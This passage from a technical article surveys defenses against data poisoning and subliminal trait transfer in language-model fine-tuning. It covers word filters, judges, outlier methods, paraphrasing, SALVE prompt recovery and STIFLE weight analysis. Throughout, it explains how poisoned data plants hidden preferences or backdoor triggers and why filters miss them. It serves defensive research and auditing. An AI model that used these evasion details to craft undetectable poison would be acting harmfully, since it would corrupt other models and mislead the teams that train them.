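|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Word counts in the dataset and a reference set | Every document with an overused word |
| Basic judge | Themes in a sample, then each document | Documents that match the themes |
| Oracle judge | A description of the attack, then each document | Documents that could serve the attack |
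| Trained classifier | Labeled clean and poisoned examples, then each document | Documents it classifies as poisoned |
| Activation clustering | Activations for all the documents | Documents in the suspect cluster |
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | The average and spread of all the embeddings | A preset number of top-scoring documents |
| Isolation forest | All the embeddings | The documents that are easiest to isolate |

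Deleting documents by score works only if individual poisoned documents tend to score differently from clean ones, however much data goes into the score. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also delete a preset number of documents, so they remove some even from a dataset with no poison in it. A list of deleted documents therefore isn't evidence of an attack.

### Old poison and new poison

Draganov and colleagues first tested their filters on attacks that other researchers had published. The basic word filter and the basic judge both found every poisoned example in a dataset with a made-up trigger word. The oracle versions both found every example in the set of harmless facts that leads a model to adopt Hitler's persona. The oracle word filter found none of a related set about Israeli dishes, but the oracle judge found all of it. So a judge can find harmless documents if it is told what they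 hint at and the hints are clear enough.

On the Phantom Transfer datasets, the word filters flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which the researchers had designed them to flag clean ones. The oracle judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8%. In the pro-UK data, it sometimes caught subtle cues, such as tea as an example of a liquid and the equation $y = mx + c$, which Americans usually write with a $b$. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of a clean dataset. If those rates held in a mixture that was 40% poison, removing the flagged examples would raise the poison fraction to nearly 42%.

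The rates are low partly because Draganov and colleagues had already filtered the poison with the same judge model, which they had told about the attack, so the oracle judge was rechecking examples it had already passed. This is a fair test, because a real attacker can also run the defender's likely filters in advance.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on each version of the data.

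| Treatment of the data | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% deleted | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Oracle word filter | 84% | 68% | 57% | 34% |
| Oracle judge | 68% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 76% | 32% |
| Oracle classifier | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% |
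| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% |

Only the oracle classifier stopped an attack completely, and it did so for only one of the four targets, Stalin, which was also the target it recognized best. A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain why the rate fell to zero, because the filtered Stalin set still had 9,346 examples. That was more than twice as many as the filtered UK set, which produced a rate of 36%. The classifier had been trained on thousands of samples of the same poison it was looking for, so its failure on the other three targets is more informative than its success on Stalin.

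The word filters and judges were also tested on three other students. Across all four students and all four targets, the success rate averaged 55.7% after the random deletion and 47.7% after the oracle judge, compared with 0.25% for clean training data. The version of the attack with a trigger also still worked after the oracle judge.

The tests of the outlier methods are less convincing. Draganov and colleagues say that their datasets are entirely poisoned unless they note otherwise, and those datasets have no clean majority for an outlier method to separate the poison from. They also took the embeddings from a general-purpose sentence encoder that had never trained on the poison. Tran and colleagues had found that their method failed on raw images and needed a network trained on the poisoned data, because that training amplifies the signal. The results show that a quick outlier check on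 ordinary embeddings won't protect a team from this attack, but they don't show how well the original methods would work on a partly poisoned dataset with a network trained on it.

Outlier detection has also failed on a real mixture, though with a different attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 benign ones from a math dataset. Most detector configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best one missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1 (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged).

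#### Poison that looks too ordinary

A filter can also fail by using an informative score in the wrong direction. Defenders often delete text with high perplexity because they expect poison to read strangely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this on three poisoned datasets. One was a sentiment-labeling dataset of short posts, where the poison was posts about AI labeled "negative". The poisoned posts had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for clean ones. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean inputs, the filter found 2.8% of the poison in one of the three datasets and none in the other two.

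Filtering by training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each answer, failed in the same way. After two rounds of training on the poisoned data, the model predicted the poisoned answers better than the clean ones, probably because they all followed one simple rule. In two of the datasets the separation was essentially perfect. Deleting the examples with the highest loss would have removed none of the poison, while deleting those with the lowest loss would have removed nearly all of it. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know in advance which to delete, because in another dataset the poisoned answers may be harder to predict than the clean ones.

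### Rewriting instead of deleting

Another defense keeps every example but has a trusted model reword the answer. It helped more than any of the filters that Draganov and colleagues tried on all four students, lowering the attack's average success rate from 55.7% to 35.9%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. A cut of about a third is more than marginal, but the attack still often succeeded, and for one student the pro-UK rate went up.

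Short answers leave little to reword. One paraphrase changed "Charlotte Bronte" to "By Charlotte Bronte". Another replaced "bin liners" with "trash bags" in a list of party supplies but kept the same three items in the same order. If part of the sentiment lies in which items the teacher picked, a faithful paraphrase will preserve it.

The defense also depends on which model rewords the documents. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal, and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was the dolphin, the student chose it 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles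 and under 4 for three other animals. For dolphins, it was still 18.1 points when the original sentences insulted them. A team that rewrites its data with a biased model could therefore add a trait to the data, at least if it then trains the same model on the result.

Rewording reliably removes odd triggers, as rephrasing web text did. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports that three different models, asked to paraphrase poisoned questions, dropped a rare-word trigger every time. When the trigger was a topic, they kept it in more than 99% of examples, and models trained on those paraphrases still had a backdoor that worked over 99% of the time.

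### A signal too weak for one document

A dataset can carry a strong signal even if no single document does. Suppose that some score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for clean documents, and that poisoned documents score 0.05 higher on average, with the same spread. If both follow a normal distribution, the difference between a random poisoned document and a random clean one has an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that the poisoned one scores higher is

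$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 51.4\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A filter that deletes the top 5% of clean documents would delete about 5.5% of poisoned ones. The word filters did about that well on Phantom Transfer.

Now take the average score of 50,000 documents. Its standard error, the typical amount by which it varies through chance, is $1/\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 0.0045$. If every document is poisoned, the average lies

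$$\frac{0.05}{0.0045} \approx 11$$

standard errors above the clean average, which chance would practically never produce. The same score that is barely better than a coin toss on one document leaves no doubt about the dataset.

This advantage shrinks quickly when only some of the documents are poisoned. For a poison fraction $f$, a shift $\delta$ and $N$ documents, the distance in standard errors is

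$$z = f\,\delta\,\sqrt{N}.$$

If 10% of the documents are poisoned, the average rises by only 0.005, or about 1.1 standard errors. About one clean dataset in eight would score that high by chance. The auditor would need 360,000 documents for this rise to equal 3 standard errors.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the clean average. If the auditor has to estimate it from another 50,000 clean documents, the gap falls from 11 standard errors to about 8. That is still large enough to detect, but the two datasets would have to match in everything except the poison. A supplier whose writers prefer longer sentences could produce a gap just as large.

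The hardest requirement is knowing which score to use. A score for warmth toward Britain won't reveal a dataset that favors Reagan, however many documents are averaged. An auditor can try many scores, but among 1,000 of them, the largest gap on clean data would typically be about 3 standard errors by chance alone. The auditor could therefore still detect a gap of 11 standard errors, but not one of 1.1.

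#### Knowing that poison is there, but not where

Averages work best when the scores of many documents each shift slightly. When a few scores shift more, it helps to count extreme scores instead. Statisticians have studied this case in genetics, where a handful of genes out of thousands may be linked to a disease. Donoho and Jin (2015) describe a test for it in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. The test compares the number of extreme scores with the number expected by chance, at many different cutoffs. In simulations, they generated a million scores and shifted one in a thousand by 2 standard deviations. The test clearly distinguished these data from data with no shifted scores.

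The same numbers show why this is little help in deciding which documents to delete. A million clean documents would produce about 32 scores above a cutoff of 4 standard deviations. With 1,000 poisoned documents among them, the expected number rises to about 54. That excess of 4 standard errors is good evidence of poison, but more than half of the 54 documents are clean, and 977 of the 1,000 poisoned documents score below the cutoff. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) treats locating such signals as much harder than detecting them.

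Scoring whole documents can also dilute a signal concentrated in a few words. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, estimated how much each part of a set of number sequences contributed to a student model's new favorite animal. Excluding the highest-scoring tokens from training usually worked better than deleting the highest-scoring sequences. In one model, deleting sequences worked well for dogs but less well for elephants, and in another model it hardly worked at all. The researchers couldn't explain the differences. They also knew which animal to look for, which an auditor would not.

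Weak scores are only part of the problem. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that judging examples one at a time is limited in principle, because an attack can consist entirely of examples that are each benign and unremarkable.

### What filters are worth, and what they cost

The team should still filter its data. Many real attackers will be less careful than Draganov and colleagues, and a filter can easily remove random characters, rare-word triggers and openly harmful answers. Filtering also forces careful attackers to use subtler poison, which may need far more examples. But a dataset that passes the filters may still contain kinds of poison they can't detect.

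A stricter cutoff removes more poison but also more clean data. Developers face this trade-off even when they filter out a whole subject, which is much easier to recognize than a hidden sentiment. In *DETER* (2026), a filter that removed 99% of medical documents discarded 20% of the corpus, and only 45% of what it removed was medical. A more balanced cutoff would have left 15% of the medical documents in. Deleting entire documents also wastes data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that only half of the tokens in documents flagged as medical were about medicine.

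When the poison is hidden, a filter deletes far more clean data for each poisoned pair it catches. Suppose 500 of the team's 50,000 pairs are poisoned, with the 0.05 shift from the example above. A filter that deletes 5% of clean pairs would remove about 2,475 clean pairs and 28 poisoned ones, leaving 472 poisoned pairs in the data. It would also delete some kinds of clean data more than others. On Phantom Transfer, the word filter reacted to the formatting of code, so a team using it would lose some of its programming examples and keep nearly all of the poison.

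Deleting the wrong examples can strengthen an attack. Hayase and colleagues tested the original spectral method on a picture dataset with a backdoor. When the dataset had between 64 and 256 poisoned pictures, the method deleted clean pictures instead, and the trigger worked more often on the retrained network than on a network trained with no defense.

A filter's flags may be more useful as a count than as a list of documents to delete. The oracle judge flagged 5.8% of the pro-UK examples, which would be 2,900 in a set of 50,000. Deleting those would barely weaken the attack. But suppose the judge flagged only 2,000 examples, or 4%, in a comparable clean set (an invented figure). The excess of 900 is about 20 standard errors, too large to be chance. The team would then have strong evidence that something about the dataset favors the UK, but only if it had already thought to test for that,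 and it still wouldn't know which pairs are responsible.

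## Recovering the instruction a whole dataset carries

An auditor who can't guess an attacker's goal needs a test that suggests it. One approach is to look for an instruction that would explain the data. If a teacher model wrote its answers while instructed to love cats, those answers should be more probable under a prompt about loving cats than under any other prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, introduces SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), a search method based on this idea. In the main experiment, SALVE identified the teacher's favorite animal from lists of numbers alone in 18 of 20 runs.

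### Why the true instruction fits best

Fine-tuning normally keeps the system prompt fixed and changes the model's weights until the training answers become more probable. SALVE keeps the weights fixed and changes the system prompt. For $n$ questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, it looks for the prompt $s$ with the lowest loss,

$$L(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr[y_i \mid x_i, s].$$

Suppose that the auditor's model is also the teacher, and that it wrote the answers under the prompt $s^*$. Let $P_s$ be the model's distribution over answers to a question under the prompt $s$. With unlimited data, the loss splits into two parts, each averaged over the questions:

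$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(P_{s^*})\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{s^*} \,\|\, P_s)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are and doesn't depend on which prompt the auditor tries. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P_s$ is from $P_{s^*}$. It is never negative and is zero when $s = s^*$, so no other prompt can have a lower loss than the true one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts add that no other prompt can tie with it, because two different inputs almost never give a language model exactly the same output probabilities.

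In an example with invented numbers, a cat-loving teacher writes the digit 7 in 12% of places, while the same model without the instruction writes it in 10%. The divergence per digit is

$$0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.10} + 0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.90} \approx 0.0021,$$

which nobody would notice in a single list. Over 10,000 digits it adds up to about 21, so the true prompt makes the data about $e^{21}$ times as probable as the ordinary prompt does, or more than a billion times.

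The proof doesn't quite cover the experiments, which used limited data, discarded badly formatted answers and often sampled from the teacher in a way that excluded unlikely tokens. A bigger gap is that the proof applies only to the prompt with the lowest loss. Nobody can try every prompt, so a search may instead find one with nearly the lowest loss, which could mean something quite different.

### From vectors to a readable prompt

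SALVE first trains a soft prompt, a series of 128 vectors that replaces the system prompt. Each vector has the same form as the model's internal representation of a token but doesn't have to match any real token, so ordinary gradient training can adjust the vectors freely to lower the loss.

The vectors fit the data well but are unreadable. SALVE therefore leaves them in place and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often turns the vectors into sensible English, though why it can do this isn't well understood. At other times it gives a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.

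To filter out the failures, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it takes the four best partial prompts, samples 16 possible next sentences for each, and tests all 64 results as ordinary system prompts by computing their loss on 256 training examples. It keeps the four with the lowest loss. After 12 rounds of this procedure, known as beam search, it returns the prompt with the lowest loss from any round. A run takes about 1.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

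Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested SALVE on 10,000 number lists for each of four animals (cats, dogs, eagles and owls), with five runs per animal. Qwen2.5-7B was both the teacher and the auditor's model. The table shows the loss on lists the search had not used, and how often the model, when given each prompt, named the animal as its favorite.

| System prompt | Loss | Runs in which the prompt named the animal | Model chose the animal |
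|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |

LARGO, an earlier method, also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words, but it has no beam search. GBDA, which uses gradients to choose the prompt's tokens directly, was one of seven methods that never named the animal. Its prompts were gibberish, yet they closed about 60% of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the true one, compared with 75% for SALVE. So a low loss alone doesn't show that a prompt describes the data, and the auditor also needs text that a person can understand.

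In another of the seven methods, GPT-5.4-mini received some of the number lists and proposed prompts over 50 rounds, with the loss of its earlier attempts as feedback. It produced generic instructions for number puzzles. The same method did recover the teacher's instruction in all five runs when that instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern that is easy to see in the answers.

### Mixed data, steered teachers and selected pairs

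A supplier's dataset is unlikely to come from one teacher with one short instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts replaced various shares of the biased lists with neutral ones and trained students on the mixtures. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which the students began to prefer it.

SALVE did much worse when the researchers gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector added to its activations instead of with a prompt. The chosen prompt named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, a candidate prompt named it, but the search chose a different one with a lower loss. The researchers suspect that a system prompt can't express everything that a change inside the model can.

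Even 22 overstates the successes, because it counts every prompt that contains the animal's name. One success for eagles was mostly a repeated list of eagles, owls, falcons and hawks. A success for dogs was a request for a sentence containing "dog", "cat", "owner", "park" and "play". From these prompts, someone who didn't know the answer could easily have picked the wrong animal or concluded there was no preference.

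Results were better for preference pairs that logit-linear selection had picked to convey flattery or general misbehavior. Here SALVE minimized the loss used in preference training. A language model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. On average, at least one guess was right 65% of the time for flattery and 75% for misbehavior.

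For 25,000 pairs chosen at random, the success rate was almost always near zero. The highest rate, 40% for flattery, came from a run in which the recovered prompt was empty. Flattery is a natural guess even without evidence, because it is a common fault in language models. An auditor should therefore give less weight to a recovered prompt that suggests flattery than to one that suggests a fondness for Ronald Reagan.

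A single run can also be misleading. With Qwen as the auditor's model, the three runs on the flattery data had success rates of 90%, 0% and 0%. Some recovered prompts also contain details unrelated to the data. One from another model combined a promise to give only compliments with a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs".

### When the student doesn't learn the trait

SALVE can find a trait in data even when a model trained on that data doesn't acquire it. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts repeated the number experiment with other models, training barely changed the favorite animal of two Llama students, but SALVE still recovered prompts that named the intended animal. The Llama students did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during both training and testing, or when they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens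 into vectors.

An alarm from SALVE is therefore evidence about the data, and a trial model that behaves normally doesn't refute it. The size of the LoRA add-on alone can determine whether a student model picks up a trait. Nief and colleagues also found that generating a new dataset changed the results more than repeating the training with a new random seed, so several trials on the same data may all produce the same misleading result.

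After an alarm, an auditor should first repeat the search on the same data and on comparable clean data. If the search keeps returning the trait only on the suspect data, the auditor should then train a student with the planned settings and test it for that trait. The test also requires a student trained on clean data for comparison, because preferences can drift without any poison. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unbiased data raised some animal preferences and lowered others, and that initially stronger preferences fluctuated more.

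If the student doesn't learn the trait, the team might reasonably use the data for that one model. It should still record the alarm, since a later model or a different add-on could learn the trait.

### Averages, trait directions and concepts

Other tests describe a whole dataset before anyone trains on it. Most take less compute than a full search for a prompt, but they require the auditor to know more in advance or to have different tools.

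#### Adding the dataset's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run every training example through the untrained model and average its internal activations at the last token. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activations while it answers a test question:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\bar h, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

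If the model now names Reagan as its favorite leader more often, the researchers predict that training on the data will have the same effect. The test took between a tenth and about a quarter as long as fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
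| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but greatly understates the effect. The prediction for New York has the right direction only relative to the control, a model trained on normal data. Training on the biased data reduced the model's preference for New York, but training on normal data reduced it slightly more, to 0.8%.

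Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as their prediction. An auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't tell which value is best. The datasets also consisted entirely of biased examples, so it's unclear how well the method works when biased and unbiased examples are mixed. The method doesn't need a clean reference dataset, but the auditor has to know which question to ask.

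A comparison with clean data may not reveal the trait either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's average activations on 512 number lists from a steered teacher with those on 512 ordinary lists, and found no trace of the teacher's preferred animal. The gradients (the weight changes that training on the lists would cause) partly revealed the animal, but not when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. SALVE works best on data from prompted teachers.

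#### Projecting the data onto traits

An auditor with a list of possible traits can measure how far the dataset points toward each one. A 2025 method called persona vectors represents a trait as a direction $v$ in the model's activations. For each training question, the auditor subtracts the activations for the model's own answer from those for the dataset's answer. The dataset's score for the trait is $\bar d \cdot v$, where $\bar d$ is the average of these differences. The directions seem fairly durable, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant.

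*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested similar scores on a list of 265 values, including playfulness and respect for intellectual property. A positive score means little by itself, because the direction for a value can include a general component that most datasets share. The researchers therefore ranked the values by score and compared the ranking with the changes they measured after training. The correlations were mostly positive, and using 1% of the data gave rankings similar to those from the full set. The researchers still call their results somewhat inconclusive.

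The projection wrongly predicted that one dataset meant to teach harmlessness would make the model safer, because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Training made the model less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than what the model would have written by itself. For preference data, the auditor should therefore compare the preferred answers with the model's own answers as well as with the rejected ones.

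#### Describing what preference data teaches

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, avoid the need for a list of traits by using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They group related features and check whether each group is more active in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones. For a preference pair $i$ and a concept $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be the share of the concept's features that are active in the preferred answer, minus the share active in the rejected one. For each cluster $B_k$ of pairs on similar topics, they compute

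$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } B_k \;-\; \text{average } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } B_k.$$

For example, a large negative value for refusals among requests framed as fiction means that the data trains the model to refuse such requests less often than others.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared its answers before and after. Their predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed ($R^2 = 0.9$), and their predictions for particular kinds of prompts explained 58%. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind the research, lists some of the lessons hidden in Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs. They include complying with requests for stories about people whose flatulence kills fish, which few people would think to test for, and praising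 users who ask nonsensical questions about physics.

Goodfire also reports finding a planted tendency to mention goblins, but the poisoned answers mentioned goblins openly, so a word count would have found it too. The method might well miss subtler poison, because $\Delta_{k,m}$ removes anything that is the same throughout the dataset. If a selection attack makes every pair lean 0.01 toward some concept, the averages inside and outside each cluster both rise by 0.01 and the difference stays the same. To detect the attack, an auditor would have to compare the overall averages with those of another dataset.

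| Test | Model access | Reference data | Traits known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | Weights, ideally of the model that wrote the data | Not for the search, but needed to interpret an alarm | None |
| Adding the average | Activations of the model to be trained | Not required, but useful as a control | The suspected trait, as a test question |
| Trait projection | Activations of the model to be trained | Another dataset, unless the auditor compares many traits | A list, with sample answers for each |
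| Concept clusters | Activations and a trained sparse autoencoder | The rejected answers serve as the reference | None |

### SALVE on the supplier's pairs

SALVE suits the team with 50,000 question-and-answer pairs better than the other tests because the team has no suspect in mind and no rejected answers. The team could run the search on half the pairs and keep the other half to check the result.

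The prompt with the lowest loss might only describe what the data openly teaches, such as giving short, polite answers. To find anything else it teaches, the team could start every candidate prompt with the supplier's own style guide and search for a sentence to add to it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts didn't test this variation.

Suppose six of ten runs add a sentence about admiring Britain. The team computes the loss on the 25,000 unused pairs, with and without that sentence. If the sentence lowers the loss by 0.02 per pair on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (both invented), the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{25{,}000} \approx 0.0032$. The improvement is about 6 standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. The team should also have its own model answer the same questions and repeat the calculation on those answers. If the sentence lowers the loss there too, it probably just improves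 the prompt in general.

Even a clear difference wouldn't prove an attack. A supplier with British writers might produce the same difference honestly, though the model could still pick up the preference. A negative result would be weaker evidence, especially if a different model wrote the answers. The proof doesn't cover that case, and the researchers didn't test SALVE on Phantom Transfer's concise answers.

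A backdoor would be harder to find. If 500 of the pairs are poisoned, a random set of 256 scoring examples will contain only two or three. Adding a sentence about the trigger might lower the loss on each poisoned pair by 0.1, but the average loss over all the pairs would fall by only 0.001, and almost any remark about style could lower it more. Hu, Koyejo and Potts suggest dividing a varied dataset into parts and finding a separate prompt for each. If one part contained most of the 500 poisoned pairs and few others, a sentence about the trigger could lower that part's average loss by nearly the full 0.1.

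## Training on separate parts of the data and comparing the results

An auditor can also divide the data, train a separate model on each part and compare the models. This takes more compute than using SALVE to search for a prompt, but it can reveal a trait that no prompt expresses well. The evidence of poisoning depends on where the poison came from. If one biased teacher wrote all the data, all the models share the trait, but if one dishonest source contributed to otherwise clean data, only one model has it. A method designed for one case can fail completely in the other.

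### What a teacher's datasets have in common

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) introduces a method for the first situation, called STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles). A single teacher model with an unknown trait generates $m$ datasets for different tasks, such as solving math problems and summarizing news. The auditor fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset separately and records the changes in its weights, $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$. Each change should contain the trait, because imitating a teacher on almost any task pulls the student model toward that teacher. The skills in each change should vary more, because each task uses a different mix of skills.

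Averaging the changes would cancel whatever is peculiar to one task, but it would keep the skills that several tasks share, and these are usually larger than the trait. STIFLE therefore gives more weight to directions in which the changes agree. It computes the mean change $\bar\Delta$ and the scatter matrix $S$, which records how the changes vary around that mean, and estimates the trait's direction as

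$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^{\top}.$$

When two directions vary independently, STIFLE's estimate is equivalent to dividing each direction's mean by its variance. Suppose the trait has a mean of 1 across the datasets and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a shared skill has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Dividing gives $1/0.1^2 = 100$ for the trait and $5/3^2 \approx 0.56$ for the skill. The skill accounts for 96% of the squared length of the plain average, but only 0.003% of that of STIFLE's estimate.

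The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The trait is present in every weight change, with the same sign, and varies less in relation to its size than any shared skill does.
2. The strength of the trait in a dataset is uncorrelated with how much that dataset uses any shared skill.
3. The datasets differ enough that their task-specific changes cancel out on average.

To make the first assumption precise, Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as $\rho = \text{variance}/\text{mean}^2$. Let $\rho_{\text{trait}}$ be the trait's inconsistency and $\rho_{\text{skill}}$ the lowest inconsistency of any shared skill. Their theorem covers the usual case, in which the shared skills are at least as large as the trait. The part of $\hat u$ that points away from the trait, as a share of its squared length, is then at most

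$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2$$

plus a small error that depends on how closely the other assumptions hold. In the example, the inconsistencies are 0.01 and 0.36, so the limit is about 0.08%.

A consistent direction is not in itself evidence of a trait. The models in the experiments had about 20 million trainable weights, and with that many dimensions there is almost always some direction along which nine weight changes are exactly equal. Egan and colleagues therefore describe STIFLE as a screening procedure that always returns a direction, which someone then has to interpret.

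#### Removing the direction and amplifying it

The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to love one of nine animals and had it write data for ten tasks. The tasks included writing number lists, code, reasoning and summaries, and continuing lists of colors, minerals, musical instruments and people's names. The researchers filtered out references to the animal, including some that a word search would miss. For example, they removed every "Lionel" and "Leo" from the lists of names written by the model that was told to love lions. All ten tasks transmitted preferences, though not for every animal. The summaries transmitted a love of whales almost perfectly but didn't transmit a love of giraffes.

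For each task, the researchers estimated the trait's direction from the other nine tasks and then removed it from the model trained on the tenth. This is a much better test than removing it from the models that produced the estimate. If $\Delta$ is the tenth model's weight change, the edited model is

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\,\hat u,$$

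so $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. In the results for owls and butterflies on five tasks, some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 always removed the preference without lowering performance on the task. But choosing that value requires a test for the preference, so the auditor has to recognize the trait first.

Much larger values of $\alpha$ can help with that. Between about 1 and 5, the preference returned and task performance fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the models mentioned the animal even when asked for their least favorite animal or for something unrelated, like the capital of France. An auditor who had never thought of owls would notice a model that mentioned them in answer to a geography question. Above about 8, the models produced nonsense. The animal's return is odd because beyond $\alpha = 1$ the edit pushes the model away from the trait's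 direction, which might be expected to make it avoid the animal.

The evidence covers one model, one size of LoRA add-on and one kind of trait. The teacher had the same instruction for every task, which makes the first assumption easy to satisfy. Egan and colleagues suggest backdoors as a subject for future work, since a trait that appears only under certain conditions may not be present in every dataset. They don't report amplifying a direction estimated from a neutral teacher's data, so it's unclear how often the test would raise a false alarm.

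### When only one dataset comes from the attacker

Suppose ten contractors each supply a dataset, and one of them is an attacker. The trait has a strength of 1 in one weight change and 0 in the other nine. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.09, so its inconsistency is $0.09/0.1^2 = 9$, compared with 0.36 for the shared skill in the earlier example. The first assumption fails, so the theorem no longer applies. Adding clean datasets increases the inconsistency, which is $m-1$ for one poisoned dataset among $m$. STIFLE cannot distinguish the trait from an honest contractor's peculiarity, and anything that all ten datasets share, such as a house style, is a better candidate.

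Egan and colleagues argue that failing to find an inconsistent trait is mostly harmless, because a student won't reliably inherit a trait that its teacher transmits erratically. This is plausible if one teacher wrote everything. But it doesn't apply to the dishonest contractor, because that contractor's dataset may transmit the trait very reliably, and the final model will train on it along with the rest.

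A method that examines one weight change at a time avoids this problem. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a "weight lens" that ranks words by how strongly a student's LoRA update points to them. It ranked the correct trait first for 25 of 30 students, while rankings based on the students' answers did so for at most 17. The lens ranks some word first even for a student with no trait, so an auditor would need to compare its output with the results for clean students.

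### Keeping what the sources agree on

Another approach is to treat anything a model learns from only one source as suspect and to train on the rest. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate model on each source's data, then have the models jointly write new answers to all the training questions. They train a fresh copy of the base model on these answers instead of the originals. This doesn't require knowing what the unwanted behavior is, or even whether there is one.

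The models write together one token at a time. In the simplest version, a token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it,

$$s(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v),$$

and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. If one of two models has learned to double a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, its score stays at 0.1. Averaging the two models would give 0.15 and keep half of the increase. Narang and colleagues prove that a common alternative, training a student to stay close to all the models, also amounts to a kind of averaging.

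A second version looks at how each model differs from the base model. If all the models raised a token's probability, or all lowered it, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it returns to the base model's probability. The two rules can give very different results when the models disagree, as in this example from the paper:

| Token | Base model | Model A | Model B | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
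|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Model A gives token b a much higher probability than the base model does. The minimum rule removes most of this increase, but b is still more likely after rescaling than in the base model. The base-relative rule removes the entire increase.

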